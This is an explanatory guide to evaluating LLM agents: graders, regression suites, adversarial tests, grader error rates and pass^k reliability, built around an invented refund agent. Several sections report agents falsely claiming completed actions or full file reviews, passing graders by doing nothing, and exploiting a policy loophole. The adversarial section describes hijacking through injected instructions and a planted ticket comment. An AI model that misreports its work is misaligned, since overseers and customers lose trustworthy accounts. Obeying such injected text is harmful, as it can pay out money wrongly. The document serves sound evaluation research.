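# Evaluating LLM agent systems: task success, regression suites, adversarial tests, and what counts as evidence

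## The parts of an agent evaluation and the three kinds of test

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for example to search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay out money. Companies use agents in areas such as software development and customer service, and they test an agent before they release it or replace it with a newer version. Agent evaluation is the work of designing those tests and interpreting their results.

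GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, notes that there is no universally agreed definition of an AI agent. In its example, a customer-service chatbot can answer a question about an order's status, while an agent can work with the shop's other software to process a return. The briefing also warns that many existing evaluation methods do not suit agents, because they ignore how an agent interacts with the systems around it. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

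Most definitions of an agent share two parts, a model and the software around it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. Engineers call that software the scaffold or, more often now, the harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the most popular definition as agent = model + harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness working together. If a team keeps the model but rewrites its instructions, it has a different agent, and the old scores may no longer hold.

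### One trial, from start to finish

The example here is an invented online shop with a refund agent, and all figures about them are also invented. The agent's instructions resemble the retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a public test of customer-service agents. The agent must confirm the customer's identity, list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, refuse requests that break the policy, and transfer the customer to a human only when it has no means of handling the request.

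A *task* is one test case with a defined starting state and success criteria. In one of the shop's tasks, the test database starts with an order for a $38 kettle, paid for by card and delivered eleven days ago. The shop gives refunds within thirty days. The agent succeeds if the final database shows the order as returned and a single $38 refund to the same card, and no other records have changed.

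Each attempt at a task is a *trial*, and each trial starts from a fresh copy of the database. The shop has a second language model play the customer from a script that the agent never sees, as *τ-bench*, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, did (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The customer opens by writing that the kettle leaks and that they want their money back.

The model has no direct access to the database. It can only output text, so it writes a *tool call*, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as an order lookup and the customer's email address. The harness recognises the format, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes a message that lists the order, the amount and the card, and asks the customer to confirm. Once the customer agrees, the model writes a second tool call, the harness issues the refund, and the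 database gains a row. Finally, the model writes a message saying that the $38 refund has gone through. This cycle is what people mean when they say that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", Willison's definition, quoted in *Inference after coding agents* (2026).

The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, with all messages, tool calls and results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, here the contents of the database. A *grader* then decides whether the trial succeeded. It can be a rule, a program, a person or another language model, known in that role as an LLM judge. For the kettle, a short program that compares the final database with the expected one will do most of the job. Yao and colleagues grade this way, with one addition. Their score for a trial is a product of two numbers, each either 0 or 1:

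score = r_action × r_output

The first score is 1 if the final database matches the only correct outcome. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, such as the amount of money saved. The agent fails the trial if either score is 0.

A database comparison misses some failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. Some of those tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database.

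For this reason, a task often has several graders. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. A program checks that the database shows the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. Another check uses the transcript to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. The task also has a limit of ten turns. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

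### The outcome and the agent's account of it

In the kettle trial, the closing message and the database agree, but the design does not guarantee this. The model generates the closing message like any other text, and the harness does not check it against the database before sending it. If the refund tool returned an error, or the model never called it, the customer may still read that the refund has gone through.

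Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success* and counted it in 9,876 published runs of eight models on τ²-Bench, of which 1,730 failed. On the airline and retail tasks, between 45% and 48% of failures ended with the agent claiming an action that had not taken place. Across all 9,876 runs, there were 616 cases of false success, or about one in sixteen. The count is based on word patterns in the closing messages and leaves a fifth of the failures unclassified, though a manual check of 200 failures agreed with it 91.5% of the time. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, false success fell to 3% of failures. Advani does not claim that the customer's access caused the drop, since only one group of tasks had this feature.

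Newer models have the same weakness. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave file-review jobs to twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, and compared each final report with the transcript. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file it had to review. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, the report claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The files fitted comfortably within what the model could read, and nobody had given it a reason to hide anything. Results were similar on long cases in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes.

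Sometimes the agent's account is wrong because the agent received bad information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site and the test setup displayed a forged success message. The agent reported the task finished without checking the order's status. The item had not been returned, but a grader that relied on the agent's last message would have passed the trial.

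LLM judges did poorly at telling from a transcript whether the agent had done the job when Advani tried five models with several different prompts on the τ²-Bench runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident wording as a sign of completion. They were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. Still, when a table records whether a refund was made, checking the table is cheaper and gives a definite answer.

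### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional software test fixes an input, runs the program and compares the output with the expected one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain why this method fails for agents in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*.

The same input can give different runs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a trial can change the rest of it. *Chronicle* (2026), which presents a method for replaying failed runs, points out that model output is not exactly reproducible even at the lowest randomness setting, that tools read data which may have changed since the original run, and that retries alter how many times a step runs. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, studied tasks that agents sometimes pass and sometimes fail. They ran each candidate task ten times, discarded those that always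 passed or always failed, and ran the rest fifty times per model, collecting successes and failures from identical starting conditions.

If the refund agent fails the kettle task once, the shop cannot tell whether the agent has a defect or had an unlucky run. Evaluators therefore repeat the trial and report a success rate, either pass@1 (the chance that a single trial succeeds) or pass^k (the chance that all k trials succeed).

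The other difficulty is that many different runs can be correct. The agent may search by email address or order number, apologise before or after the lookup, and explain the thirty-day rule or leave it out, and all of these runs can end with the same row in the database. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a tester has to accept a range of behaviour without letting real failures through. Anthropic advises against graders that demand a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes the test's designers had not thought of. In one τ²-Bench flight-booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that got the customer a better result, but it failed the task as written.

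That advice is in slight tension with Huo and colleagues' other point, that many failures are visible only in the transcript. The two are compatible if the grader requires only the steps that the shop itself requires. Such a grader would fail an agent that issued a refund without the customer's confirmation, even if the database looked correct, but would accept lookups in any order.

### Three questions about one agent

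All agent tests use tasks, trials and graders. What a score means depends on how the testers chose the tasks, which they do in three main ways.

A *capability evaluation* measures how much the agent can do. It uses tasks that the agent struggles with, so the score should start low and leave room to improve. For the refund agent, these might be orders split over two cards, or a customer who changes their mind halfway through. Once the agent passes nearly every task, the evaluation can show little further improvement.

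A *regression suite* tests whether the agent can still do what it used to do. Testers pick tasks that the agent already passes, such as the plain kettle refund, and rerun them after every change. Some may be old capability tasks that have become easy. Anthropic's guide puts the expected pass rate at nearly 100%, and a drop signals that something has broken. The suite is needed because a change that improves the agent's handling of some cases can worsen its handling of others. An instruction to be more generous with upset customers may help the agent pass some hard cases but also lead it to give refunds on day forty.

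In an *adversarial test*, people or programs create tasks to try to make the agent fail or do harm. Red teaming is one form of it. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international evaluation network, describes red-team testing as probing AI systems to find vulnerabilities and lists it separately from evaluations of how well agents perform. One well-known method is hijacking, which FedScoop describes as an agent taking in data that contains malicious instructions meant to make it act harmfully. A refund agent is an obvious target because it reads text from strangers and can pay out money. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support-desk task with a simpler trick, a comment planted in the ticket in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount.

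An average over typical customers is a poor measure of this kind of risk, because an attacker looks for a message that works and then sends it again. Testers therefore look for the worst case, and even a single successful attack must be investigated. They usually also report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved their goal for a stated number of attempts.

The same score can therefore be good or bad. A score of 95% on a capability evaluation suggests that the test is almost too easy to measure further improvement. On a regression suite, it means that the agent now fails one in twenty tasks it used to pass. If the agent withstands 95% of attack attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs twenty tries on average to get through.

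### Version A and version B

The shop's customers deal with version A of the refund agent today. Version B is the candidate to replace it. The team has run all three kinds of test, with these invented results:

| Test | Size | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | 100 tasks | 70% | 76% |
| Regression suite | 60 tasks | Already handles these tasks | Fails 3 |
| Adversarial test | 200 single attack attempts | No figure | 8 succeed |

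These results don't settle whether version B should ship. A team that looked only at the first row would probably release it, because it does better on the hard tasks, but a gain of six points on a hundred tasks may be partly luck. The three regression failures may be bad runs that would pass on a second try, or they may reflect a fault that pays customers twice. Eight of the 200 attacks succeeded, and how serious that 4% is depends on what each attacker gained and how often they could repeat the attack. Without a figure for version A, the team cannot tell whether B is more vulnerable than the agent already handling its refunds.

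## Write tasks and graders that measure what they are meant to

The shop measured success rates of 70% and 76% for the two versions of its agent. How well those figures measure the agent's handling of refunds depends on the tasks and the graders. Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist around two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks for comparing agents. Seven had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity.

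CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, had a flaw in its test environment and another in its grader. One of its attacks requires the agent to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. Agents could reach that server themselves over the test's own network, so they could pass without attacking the website. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%. In a different attack, the agent has to make the site's database pause, and the grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. The log records the command even if the database never executes it, which inflated scores by 32.5%.

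### From an ability to a task

Writing tasks and graders starts with a sentence that states the ability being tested, including when the agent should refuse. For the shop, it could be "The agent refunds orders that the policy allows, to the card the customer paid with, and refuses the rest." "Handles refunds well" is too loose because it doesn't settle whether an agent that refunds an angry customer on day forty has passed. Anthropic recommends taking concrete cases from the support queue and the bug tracker, which contain problems that real users had.

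By Anthropic's standard, a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Many published tasks don't meet this standard. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found the instructions too vague in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. In one example, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one of them. An agent that charges the other card fails even though it followed the instructions.

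Experts will also disagree with a grader that checks for something the agent wasn't told to do. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks in only one location. The research organisation METR found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a certain score but passing required a higher one, which penalised models that followed the instructions.

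Some requirements appear only in the company's policy. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refund task requires a confirmation before the refund and a report after it, even if the task text mentions neither. The experts therefore need to read the policy as well as the customer's request.

The flight-booking task in *τ²-Bench* is a harder case. Opus 4.5 failed it by using a loophole in the fare rules to find the customer a better result. An airline might agree that this was a failure, since the loophole costs it money. An expert in customer care and an expert in ticket revenue could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the agent should pass. The task's author has to either close the loophole in the policy or add the new booking to the accepted results.

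Once the task is clear, the author makes a *reference solution*, a way of completing it that passes every grader. For the kettle, this is an order lookup, a confirmation from the customer, one refund of $38 and a closing message. Running it shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct result. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tasks with emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions automatically and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, which turned up 101 that needed correction. It also had a person attempt some of the tasks that every model had failed in every trial, and the person completed them. Without such a check, it is hard to distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, the task is probably broken.

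The reference solution can be wrong. In τ-bench, the airline's policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. One answer key had the agent send a $150 certificate to a customer who didn't want to change or cancel, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Replaying the reference solution cannot catch this error, because the grader's expected result comes from that same solution. Someone has to compare the solution with the policy line by line, and even then some errors remain. *SALUS* (2026) reports that a manual check found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into database queries. The benchmark maintainers' own manual update, published in November 2025, had left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged.

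The set also needs cases where the agent should not act. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A team that tests only questions that call for a search may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. The shop's set likewise needs a case with a kettle on day forty and one with a customer who fails the identity check. The correct result of such a task is often an unchanged database, so the task is easy to pass by accident.

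### What code, judges and people miss

A code grader is fast and cheap and returns the same result every time, but it can reject correct work in a form its developer did not expect. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, one grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, so the grader accounts for only part of the rise.

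Code graders can also be too lenient. In SWE-bench, agents try to repair real software, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid repair. The benchmark's makers then drew 500 tasks from those that passed the screening. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

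For graders that compare the final state of a database, Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every state that a successful agent could reach and checking the records that should have stayed the same. The expected state should also be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by chance. The shop's grader checks that no other record has changed, as they recommend.

An LLM judge handles unexpected wording better and can assess things a database doesn't record, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. But it may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and Advani's experiments showed that a confident closing message easily misleads it. The judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted an empty reply as correct when the expected answer was "N/A". Zhang and colleagues have a sensible rule for graders that can read both the transcript and the database.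 If both bear on a requirement, the database decides.

Human graders are the standard against which other graders are checked, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench without knowing that Cuadron and colleagues had already done so. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, and on each of the other nine only one team found a fault.

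Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and people sparingly, to check the other graders. In the shop, code can check the refund, the amount, the date and the card. An LLM judge can assess the explanation, and a member of staff can review a sample of the verdicts.

### Calibrating a judge against human labels

A team can find out how far to trust a judge by having people grade a sample of trials and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing the judge's criteria while reading one set of transcripts and measuring its accuracy on a different set, because the criteria may fit only the transcripts used to write them. The people should give their verdicts before seeing the judge's. The sample also needs enough failures to estimate how many of them the judge wrongly passes. A hundred trials of an agent that succeeds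 95% of the time contain about five failures, which is too few.

Simple agreement can mislead. If 90% of the trials are successes, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human graders 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

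It also helps to count missed faulty tasks separately from sound tasks wrongly flagged as faulty. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the faulty τ-bench tasks from transcripts of failed runs, and compared the answers with their own list of 25 faulty tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of them but also flagged 12 sound tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine sound ones. Judges that make these errors are useful for choosing which tasks people should check, but deleting every task they flag would remove sound ones.

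If the judge grades poorly, Anthropic suggests clearer criteria, a separate judge for each criterion, and permission to answer "Unknown" when the transcript lacks enough information. The shop could ask one judge whether the agent explained the thirty-day rule correctly and another whether it was polite, so that politeness does not raise the score of a wrong explanation.

### Trying to fool the grader

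Before using a grader, the team should try it on an agent that does nothing. Such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Doing nothing gains much less in the retail tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible to grant. Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passes a few more tasks, because the graders for those tasks only search the agent's messages for a certain piece of text.

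Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity, since it passes without knowing any ticket rules. They also list it as a failure of the grader, which accepts a result that takes no effort to reach. The usual fix is to require evidence of the refusal. For the kettle on day forty, the shop's grader could fail a do-nothing agent by requiring that the agent look up the order, issue no refund and tell the customer that the thirty days had passed.

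Doing nothing is only the crudest wrong answer. To check the official graders of several benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues built sets of attempts that ranged from correct to worthless. For *τ²-Bench*, these included an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. The checks varied by benchmark, but they included the following:

- The grader accepts the reference solution, and across all the attempts it accepts some and rejects others.
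- If someone deletes one of the grader's checks, the verdict on at least one attempt changes.
- A person examines every verdict that differs from the intended one.
- Three repeated runs of the grader agree.

The deletion test is the least obvious of these. If the shop removes the check on the refund amount and all verdicts stay the same, then none of its test attempts pays a wrong amount, and the shop can't tell whether the check works. It should add a test attempt that refunds $83 instead of $38, and perhaps one that pays the customer twice.

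The attempts should also include correct runs that look unusual, because a grader that is too strict can do as much damage as one that is too lenient. Zhang and colleagues had language models write graders and found that, judged against the official graders, they erred mainly by rejecting correct work. The best set's agreement with the official graders reached a κ of 0.79 on τ²-Bench but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, so a team that has a model write its graders needs to test them just as carefully. An agent may still find a way to exploit the test that these checks miss, and detecting that requires an audit of its actual runs.

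### The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench

Model developers used τ-bench widely before anyone had checked its tasks this closely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits Cuadron and colleagues with finding errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and reports a reliability study on the other 26. Excluding the faulty tasks makes a large difference to scores. The best success rate is 58.8% on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original 50 tasks and 83.1% on its page for the 26 clean tasks.

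Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of removing them, correcting answer keys and adding detail to instructions. They then ran three models on both versions of the airline set:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first, gaining more than 33 points, while Qwen3-Thinking gained about nine. These figures are averages over only three runs, but the difference between the two gains is large. If the faults had lowered every score by the same amount, the original benchmark would still have been good for choosing between models.

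In their separate review, Kirgis and colleagues counted 25 faulty tasks. In nine, the answer key violated the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a date of birth in the answer key that differed from the one in the customer's record. They measured 13 agents by pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

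That rise does not by itself show that the tasks were faulty. The reviewers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing low-scoring tasks raises an average whatever the reason for the low scores. The contradictions the reviewers found in individual tasks are the evidence that those tasks were faulty. The criteria for the LLM judges covered only failed runs, so the review also could not find tasks that agents pass too easily. In the corrected version of the certificate task, for example, the agent should look up the customer and the booking and change nothing. The answer key now agrees with the policy, but a grader that only compares databases would pass an agent that did nothing.

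The benchmark's maintainers have since published τ³-bench, a new version with more than 75 task fixes according to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*. A τ-bench score therefore means little without the task version.

### Correct work scored as failure

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how often graders fail honest, correct work by agents that operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. The study used 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed each run, including its screenshots, and judged whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. They labelled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which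 the models agreed. The human labels determined the final verdict for these 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed. The models' shared verdict was used for the other 46.

Of the 150 runs graded as failures, 23 were graded incorrectly (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result, and in the other seven the task was broken. Another five runs did not contain enough evidence to decide whether the grade was correct.

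| Benchmark | Runs scored as failures | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The causes differ between benchmarks. WebArena grades by comparing text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one ran into a search engine error and then a bot check. WorkArena checks records in a business database, much as the shop does, and had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. That is encouraging for the shop, but the sample is too small to show that such graders never reject correct work.

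The 15.3% depends on difficult judgements. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the two human groups agreed 85.6% of the time, a κ of 0.59. The share of wrong verdicts was 7.7% in one of the four sets of labels and 20.2% in another. Both models also found fewer wrongly rejected solutions without screenshots, with GPT-5.5's count falling from 14 to eight and Claude's from ten to six. Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, their study gives no estimate of how many failed runs the benchmarks scored as successes.

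### How grader error shifts a success rate

A grader makes a *false positive* when it passes a trial that failed, and a *false negative* when it fails a trial that succeeded. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of real successes that it fails. Together they determine the score:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

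Suppose an agent actually succeeds in 70% of trials, and the grader passes 5% of failed trials and rejects 10% of successful ones. Out of 1,000 trials, 700 succeed, and the grader passes 630 of them. The other 300 fail, and the grader passes 15 of them. The reported success rate is based on 645 passes, so it is 64.5%.

In this example, the grader records 355 failures, but 70 of them (about 20%) were really successes, even though the grader fails only 10% of good work. The 15.3% that Dong and colleagues found is also a share of recorded failures, so it is not the false-negative rate used in the formula.

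The same grader can also overstate an agent's success rate. With these error rates, the score is too high for any agent whose true success rate is below one third and too low for any agent above that. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would score 13.5%.

A team that has estimated both error rates from human labels can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

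If the shop's grader had the error rates in the example, version A's 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 76.5%, and version B's 76% to about 83.5%. The gap would grow from six points to seven. The corrected figures are only as accurate as the estimated error rates, which come from a limited sample and from people who also make mistakes.

This calculation assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both versions, which may not be true. Suppose it passes 5% of failures for both but fails 10% of A's successes and only 2% of B's, perhaps because developers used this grader's verdicts to adjust B's instructions. Then A and B would both have a true success rate of about 76.5%, and B's six-point lead would come entirely from the grader's errors. To rule this out, the shop has to have people label a sample of trials from each version by hand, without knowing which version produced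 them.

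## Measure how reliably the agent succeeds

Even with a perfect grader, version A's 70% is an average, so it doesn't show whether the agent handles the same request the same way each time. If two customers make the same complaint about the same leaking kettle, one may get a refund and the other may not. To measure consistency, the shop has to run each task several times and use a measure that takes the repeats into account.

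### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators use pass@1, the chance that a single trial succeeds; pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds; and pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. Each is averaged over tasks.

To estimate them, a team runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, give the following formulas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a and is 0 when b is larger than a.

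pass@1 = average over tasks of c / n

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fractions count groups of trials. Suppose the agent succeeds at the kettle task in seven of ten trials. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 35 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for this task is 35/120, or 29%. Only one group has no successes, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%.

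Cubing the observed success rate would be simpler, but it gives 34% here and overestimates on average. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time and is run twice. The true chance of two successes is 25%. Squaring the observed rate gives 0%, 25% or 100% for zero, one or two successes, which averages 37.5% over many repetitions. The counting formula gives 100% when both trials succeed and 0% otherwise, which averages 25%.

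Pass@k suits tasks where a reliable check can identify the good attempts. Yao and colleagues give the example of code generation with tests, where a programmer can let the agent try ten times and keep a version that passes. A refund agent can't rely on retries in this way, because a correct second attempt does not recover money that the first one sent to the wrong card. Yao and colleagues therefore propose pass^k for customer service. Pass@1 still matters to the shop, since it estimates the share of customers the agent will serve correctly if their requests resemble the test tasks. Pass^k adds information about whether the agent keeps failing on the same requests.

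### Agents with the same average

Two agents can both score 70% on 100 tasks in different ways. One always passes the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30. The other has a 70% chance of passing each task. The table adds a third agent, which always passes half the tasks and has a 40% chance of passing each of the rest.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 70 tasks, always fails 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
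| Passes every task 70% of the time | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| Always passes 50 tasks, passes 50 tasks 40% of the time | 70% | 96% | 51% |

The shop could work around the agent that always fails the same 30 tasks by sending those requests to staff. The agent with a 70% chance on everything fails just as many customers, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Its pass@5 of 99.8% shows that it can do nearly every task, so its developers should look for what changes between runs before they look for a missing skill.

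The correct way to estimate pass^k is to raise each task's success rate to the power k and then take the average. For the mixed agent, this gives half of 1 plus half of 0.4⁵, or 51%. Raising the average score to the power k instead gives 0.7⁵ = 17% for all three agents, which is right only for the one with the same chance of success on every task. If trials at a task are independent, this shortcut gives the lowest pass^k possible for that average, and any difference between tasks makes the true figure higher.

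The shop can tell from its averages only that version A's pass^5 is between 17% and 70% and version B's is between 25% and 76%, so version B could be less dependable than version A despite its higher average.

Real agents show large gaps between these measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business-workflow tasks 20 times each, with these results for four of the models:

| Model | pass@20 | pass^20 |
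|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. If Astra had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it almost always passes. The pass^20 figures are somewhat higher than the share of tasks passed in all 20 trials, because the paper raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, and a task with 19 successes still contributes 0.36. For example, GPT-5.2 passed all 20 trials on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but its pass^20 in the table is 11.8%.

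Differences in reliability also appear with fewer runs. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergency procedures, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash had similar average success rates, 58.9% and 59.4%, but Qwen passed all three runs on 37 of the 73 tasks and Gemini on 31. When runs failed because the agent left out required steps, the same model had performed between 44% and 89% of those steps in another run of the same task, depending on the model. This suggests lapses more than missing knowledge.

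*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks five times. Of the 24 that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. The average scores stayed close to those of the original runs because lucky passes and unlucky failures cancelled out, so a stable average is not evidence that an agent behaves consistently on individual tasks.

### Long tasks and the compounding argument

A kettle refund takes a few steps, but an agent that repairs software may take a hundred. A common argument is that such long tasks are likely to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p and any error makes the whole task fail, the agent completes N steps with probability p^N. At 99% per step, that is about 50% over 70 steps.

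*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula around to find the task length H at which an agent succeeds at a chosen rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent with 99% step accuracy can complete a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it can complete a 693-step task half the time, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets it handle tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

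The argument assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally difficult and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Measurements cast doubt on all three assumptions. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step in a software task was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. When agents operated a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. One error may lead to the next, but some of the pattern could also arise because every step is more likely to go wrong in a hard task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that direct measurements of dependence between steps in deployed agents are scarce, and cites a small positive correlation in one of four conditions.

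Clustered errors can make fully correct runs more common. If 100 errors fall at random across 100 runs, about 37 runs contain none, but if the errors come in bursts of ten, about 90 runs contain none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that dependence between errors can move the chance of a fully correct run well above or below p^N.

That paper also has a simple model of recovery. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with the error still in place has a 5% chance of ruining the run. An agent that never repairs its errors has an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps. A 50% chance of repairing an existing error at each step raises that to 77%. In the *Locating Hidden Failures* data, real agents never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of runs with a mistake.

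*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) offers the most direct test of the compounding argument. Its tasks are chains of up to 20 linked pieces of work, and agents also attempt each piece separately. Multiplying the separate success rates predicts the success rate for the whole chain without assuming that the pieces are equally difficult. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate pieces on average, which predicts about 35% for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grader checks only the end of the chain and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can make some mistakes along the way and still pass. The paper attributes the rest to genuine competence.

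*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently from step to step as a useful baseline, but one that nobody has confirmed as a law. Runs seem either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers cannot yet predict what triggers a derailment. A team therefore has to test its agent on long tasks to learn how well it does on them.

### How rankings change with task length

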